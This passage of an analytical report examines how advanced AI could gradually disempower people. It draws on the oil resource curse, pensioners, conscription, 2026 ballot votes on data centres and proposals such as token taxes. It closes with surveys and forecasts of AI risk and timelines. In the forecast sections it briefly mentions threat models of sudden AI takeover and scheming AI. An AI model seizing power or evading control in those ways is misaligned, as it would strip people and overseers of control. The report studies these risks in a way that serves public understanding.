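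The second objection is that until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross think oil money helped autocrats survive the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, though they say they can't prove that nationalisation was the reason.

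The estimated effect is modest and depends on the date chosen for the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Even among authoritarian oil producers, oil accounts for only about 4.5% of the variation in scores over time. Andersen and Ross consider such estimates too low because the estimates also include democracies, where other studies find that oil has no average effect.

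Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that there is a worldwide effect and trace the apparent curse to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. Their explanation is hard to rule out because there are so few cases. Andersen and Ross list eleven countries that were significant oil producers from 1960 onwards, and six of them are on the Persian Gulf.

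Oil money has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980. This supports Drago and Laine's expectation about autocracies with AI income, but it is much weaker evidence that democracies would stop being democratic. The history of nationalisation also suggests that AI will affect countries differently. The United States and China could tax their own large AI companies. Most other governments would be more like those of oil-producing countries in 1950, with foreign companies taking the profits. They would collect less tax from wages and have no AI windfall to replace it, so their immediate problem would be a lack of money rather than independence from their citizens.

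### Why some rulers share the money

Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south.

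Automated policing could make a ruler less willing to fund welfare. Suppose staying in power is worth £100 billion a year to him, and the chance of a successful revolt is 10% a year. His expected loss is £10 billion a year. If spending £6 billion on welfare lowers the chance to 2%, it saves him £8 billion, so he pays. If surveillance and armed drones have already lowered the chance to 3%, welfare can save him at most £3 billion, so he keeps the money. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have this effect. They add that a ruler who shares under threat can return to repression later, and conclude that a country probably needs to be a democracy already to escape the curse.

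When Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. Its government saved much of the income in a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with relatively strong democracies avoided the harm. Venezuela is one exception. It was an oil-producing democracy for four decades from 1958 but is no longer democratic.

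Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which is encouraging because many countries would also be democracies when advanced AI arrived. But Norway has continued to need its people's work. Most of them have jobs, and around 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway's history shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, which is easier than governing people whose work has no value.

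### Voting without working

Retired people are a closer test, because they have influence but cannot strike. In July 2024 the British government withdrew a winter heating payment from about ten million pensioners. The government's popularity fell, it did badly in local elections the following May, and in June 2025 it restored the payment to most of them. Votes and public sympathy were enough to reverse the policy within a year.

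Other people without wages have done worse than pensioners. Britain froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020 while raising the state pension by at least 2.5% every year. Younger claimants vote less than pensioners, and many voters think pensioners have earned their money through a lifetime of work. People might treat a 30-year-old whose occupation disappeared with the sympathy they give pensioners or the suspicion they often show towards the unemployed.

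If AI took most jobs, people without wages would be a majority and could outvote everyone else. That would give them more electoral power than pensioners have now, since pensioners have to persuade workers to support them. But if a government ignored the result of a vote, displaced workers might have no other way to put pressure on it. Pensioners' political success is little evidence of what would happen then, because pensioners have the support of people who work.

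Military service offers another comparison. Drago and Laine use an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite held power. Iron was common enough to arm many infantry, and power and wealth became less concentrated. After Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and the country gave nearly all men the vote within the decade. Britain extended the vote to almost all adult men, and to many women, in 1918. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

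Needing soldiers gives a government a reason to make concessions, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for democracy. Rome's emperors relied on large infantry armies, and the Soviet Union had millions of conscripts but no free elections. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in the army, and Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, six years after its last conscripts finished their service.

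Losing the need for conscripts has been less dangerous than the theory might suggest. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and no young man lost his vote as a result. Groups have often used temporary leverage to win rights that outlasted it. This is the best historical argument against Kulveit and colleagues on this step. But volunteer soldiers are still citizens, who have families outside the barracks and can refuse to fire on them, and an army of machines would remove that protection.

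### How people are using their influence now

People can still obstruct AI when they want to. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* describes the November 2026 American midterm elections as evidence of growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley's vision. The clearest results were local. CNBC counted 41 measures on data centres that went to voters in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

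The results show that people have leverage as residents that doesn't depend on their jobs. AI needs land, power and water, and a community that controls these can refuse to provide them. This fits Myerson's case for local institutions. The leverage would weaken if companies could always find a willing town, or if a national government overruled the unwilling ones. Opponents talked mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the votes weren't against replacing workers. They also wouldn't prevent it, because an office in a town without a data centre can use AI that runs in another state.

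California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a closed construction zone and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A regulator can evidently still stop an automated service quickly, but California acted to protect road users, not taxi drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that is right, a regulator who cares only about safety will eventually have a reason to favour driverless cars.

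The new rules at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are closer to a direct check on displacement. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee worries that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and one author of each paper must explain it on video. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. The rules therefore try to ensure that people understand the work, even if AI finds the proofs. Submissions still rose to 1,665, from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. STOC can set such conditions because researchers want its approval. A firm selling software has no similar power over customers who only care whether the software works.

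The US federal government mostly opposes strong regulation of AI. Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, although he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Earlier that month he had told Reuters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Kulveit and colleagues expect competing states to reason this way. But the government can still intervene. In June its Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. This is evidence that the executive branch has power over a developer, but it doesn't show that the public has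 power over either of them.

These cases don't show what would happen after mass displacement, because others still need all the voters, regulators and researchers involved. Jedlička's argument that resistance would begin early fits the local votes best, though most of those voters were resisting something other than the loss of their jobs.

AI might also make voters more effective. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. It also raises a darker possibility, in which a state uses AI to watch everyone. Better-informed voters would be harder to mislead, but they would still need a way to remove a politician who no longer cared what they knew.

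### Taxes, shares and reserved roles

Most proposals for dealing with displacement protect people's income. Fewer protect their influence, and a remedy for one can damage the other.

| Proposal | Would it protect income? | Would it protect influence? | Could one country adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on automating jobs | Yes, for people who keep their jobs | Partly, since they could still strike | More easily for local services than for exporters |
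| Tax on AI use | If the government shares the revenue | Not by itself | Yes, but AI powers might retaliate |
| Public fund that owns AI shares | Yes, while governments keep paying out | Very little | Yes, if it can afford the shares |
| Shares that individuals own | Yes, if the shares keep their value | Slightly, through shareholder votes | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Government roles reserved for people | Only for those who hold them | Yes, if they can refuse orders | Easily for courts, with difficulty for armies |

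The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend would slow the replacement of workers and so preserve some of their leverage. It would be hard to administer, because a tax office would have to distinguish jobs a firm had automated from jobs it no longer needed for other reasons. Exporters that paid the tax could also lose orders to foreign rivals that didn't, though local businesses such as hairdressers and care homes have few foreign rivals.

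In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer to tax the use of AI. A token is a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, and developers already bill many customers by the token. The tax would be a percentage of the bill, such as 10%. The customer's country would collect it, so countries without AI companies could raise money too. Cloud companies would check developers' token counts. Auditors can't yet do this reliably without access to the models' inner workings, and a firm that ran an open model on its own computers might avoid the tax.

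A token tax would do little to save jobs. If AI did a $100,000 job for $5,000, even a 100% tax would raise the cost only to $10,000. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. That exemption could cover much of the AI that replaces office workers, which would work against their aim of removing the tax advantage that machines have over people.

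The tax wouldn't yet support many people either. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, and a 10% tax on all of it would raise $6.7 billion, or around $25 for each American adult. The tax would raise more as the industry grew, but the government would also depend more on the industry. A state that paid for everything by taxing AI would be in the position that Drago and Laine warn about. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens, but that doesn't guarantee that later governments will share the money.

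A country acting alone could face pressure from abroad. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its AI Act, because a large market is harder to pressure.

Sharing ownership avoids some of these problems. Alaska has put part of its oil money in a public fund and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore the dividend in full, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula would give. The size of such a payment depends on politics, even in a democracy whose voters care a great deal about it. Giving individuals their own shares would make the income harder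 to take away, though the state would still have to enforce their property rights.

Owning shares in companies gives citizens only limited control over them. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which provides a large income but doesn't let Norwegians decide what those companies do. Citizens who jointly held most of an AI company's voting shares could choose its directors, but they would find it hard, as voters do with governments, to judge decisions they didn't make and may not understand.

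Reserving roles for people works differently, because a few officials can protect many others. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that people should deliberate over the most important government decisions even when AI would decide faster, because they lose the ability to do so if they don't use it. In Sahoo's simulations, milder safeguards such as a right to contest AI's decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. Those figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data about real governments, so they illustrate the argument and aren't forecasts. A better reason to doubt that a human signature is enough is that the Polish clerks almost never overruled their computer.

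To keep a check on rulers, the most important roles to reserve for people are those in which a refusal could stop a ruler from acting. Police officers, judges, election officials and soldiers have such roles, but most accountants don't. A country could keep people as police officers, judges and election officials without waiting for other countries to do the same, because its courts and police don't compete with foreign ones. Reserving soldiers' roles for people is harder, because an army that kept people in every unit might lose to one that didn't. A country that kept human police but automated its army would therefore also need to stop its leaders from using the army at home.

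## How likely and how soon experts and forecasters think it is

Hardly anyone has published a probability for gradual disempowerment alone. The best-known figures combine it with extinction, sudden takeover by AI, or both. Someone who gives a high figure may therefore still think Kulveit and colleagues are wrong about how people would lose control.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

The most quoted figure comes from a survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, counted 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%.

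*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some people gave very high answers.

A researcher who feared an engineered pandemic and one who feared a slow loss of influence could both have answered 5%. It is also unclear whether people who are comfortable but powerless count as severely disempowered. Respondents who thought they don't would have left relative disempowerment out of their estimates.

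The wording also affected the answers. Grace's group asked other respondents, chosen at random, how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. The median was 10%, compared with 5% when the question didn't specify this cause. It should have been no higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could lead to those outcomes. A third version, which asked about AI causing them within 100 years, also had a median of 5%.

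The sample may also lean towards people who take the question seriously. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing and reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. That is good evidence that the result didn't come from people who were already very worried about AI, but these respondents' lack of thought about the subject also makes their estimates less authoritative. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

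Researchers can also seem less preoccupied with extinction when they are asked a different question. Ananya Karanam of University College London describes the results of a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers about what worried them most as "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. The two results needn't conflict, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation.

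People attending a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk gave an average answer of 50.5% before it began. The question differed slightly from the earlier one and was asked more than two years after it, but this audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

### Individual estimates

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy. Both are computer scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gives 10–20%, and Hendrycks gives more than 80%. These people aren't all estimating the same thing. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 22% chance of an AI takeover.

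Most such numbers aren't calculated. One person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls them a "gut feeling". As Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, while other people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

Duvenaud's estimate is one of the highest among researchers on gradual disempowerment. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he gave a 70–80% chance that by 2100 the world will have lost almost everything he values. Wiblin asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only the combined figure. He had already said that the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment, followed by an alignment failure or a faster takeover. Much of his 70–80% may therefore come from scenarios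 that end in a takeover.

Duvenaud's estimate also depends heavily on what he values. He expects competition to replace people with beings that care about little except growth, and he counts that as doom even if the beings are fairly interesting. He said his estimate would fall to 5–10% if he thought a flourishing competitive future was good whoever lived in it. The remaining risk would be that a stable ruling power locked in the wrong values. Two people who agreed on every prediction behind his estimate could therefore give estimates that differ by 60 percentage points or more.

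Davidson comes closest to estimating separately how likely people are to lose control even if AI is aligned. He guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That is only a ratio, but if he gave those other dangers 30%, it would imply about 3%. A reader who commented on Kulveit and colleagues' paper gave a figure of roughly 40%, compared with about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI. But the 40% included extreme power concentration, which Davidson treats as a separate danger.

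### When AI might be able to replace people

Forecasts of timing are more precise, but they are mostly about what AI will be able to do. Among prominent forecasts, the earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. They mean AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

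Their main reason is that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR said it would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person, so reaching the milestone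 wouldn't by itself make replacing anyone worthwhile.

Ege Erdil, an economist and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later than the AI Futures Project does. In a discussion reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, disagree mainly about whether AI could rapidly improve AI without much more computing hardware. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

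| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers to the best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% before 2100; median of 2050 if it happens by then |
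| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median of 2047 if it happens by then |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives this century. Combined with the 80% chance that it does, this implies about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, or about 20% overall. Lifland's group give a higher probability to a more demanding level of ability eleven years earlier, so different definitions don't explain the whole gap. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered six months before METR published its estimate.

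Mowshowitz (2026), who takes rapid progress seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He also thinks many people are reacting in November to evidence they should have taken into account months before.

### What economists expect to happen to work

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, March 2026) reports a survey that separated what AI can do from what it does to the economy. The 69 economists among the respondents gave a 14% chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

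In that scenario, the median economist expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of the fall, equivalent to around ten million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth.

Even with AI this capable, then, economists expect the workforce to keep most of its current share of the population. That is far from the near-total replacement that Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs, and from the collapse in wages in Korinek and Suh's model. But the economists were very unsure, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050. Participation figures can also understate displacement, because they still count people who have lost a job and are looking for another.

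Karger's group also asked about workers' share of national income, as Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* notes, but its main findings are about participation, growth and wealth.

Most of the disagreement among survey respondents about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less came from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Better forecasts of AI progress therefore wouldn't settle the argument about jobs.

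### What forecasters have got wrong

Expert panels have sometimes underestimated how fast AI would advance. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours.

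The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their best-known scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. The group's forecasts also change a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding more than a year earlier after three months of new evidence. By August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they now think was under way by November.

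This record is a reason to expect the milestone earlier than the panel's median of 2050, but it doesn't justify much confidence in 2027.

People who worry about catastrophe still seem able to forecast well in the short term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate. They could check those forecasts within a year, but nobody has a record of predicting when a civilisation will permanently lose control of itself.

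Readers can also mistake what a forecast is about. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the panellists had been forecasting what other panellists would say, so the 23% in the panel's first results wasn't necessarily the chance they gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. Every expert could expect a quarter of the panel to call progress rapid while being nearly certain that the majority wouldn't.

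Duvenaud is trying to make long-range forecasts testable. He and several colleagues are training a language model only on text written before 1930. They can then ask it to predict the headlines of 1940, see which ways of asking give the best predictions, and use those with a current model. Another of Kulveit's co-authors, Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is working on an index of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud admits that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are still very vague and hard to measure.

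### From capability to lost influence

Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI gains some ability, when it changes the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Only forecasts of the last are forecasts of permanent disempowerment. If an AI could do every office job in 2028, firms might still take years to adopt it, and people who lost their jobs might still control their governments.

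Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all office work by 2040, and a 10% chance that people would then permanently lose their influence. They would put the chance of people losing influence this way at 5%. If new evidence made them certain that AI will have this ability by 2040, their estimate would rise only to 10%, unless the evidence also changed their mind about what would follow.

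The speed of AI progress could change expectations about its consequences, because it affects how long people have to respond. If AI surpassed top experts before 2028, that would happen before the next US presidential election. Americans would have voted in at least three presidential elections before full automation if it came in 2040, and at least six if it came in 2050. Voters might waste that time, but they would be able to see which jobs and decisions AI had already taken over.

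A very fast transition would also leave less time for the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Firms, governments and families would barely have begun handing their roles to AI by 2028, so a catastrophe that year would more probably be a sudden AI takeover or a seizure of power by whoever controlled the AI. Short timelines make the overall danger more urgent, but gradual disempowerment may be a smaller part of it.
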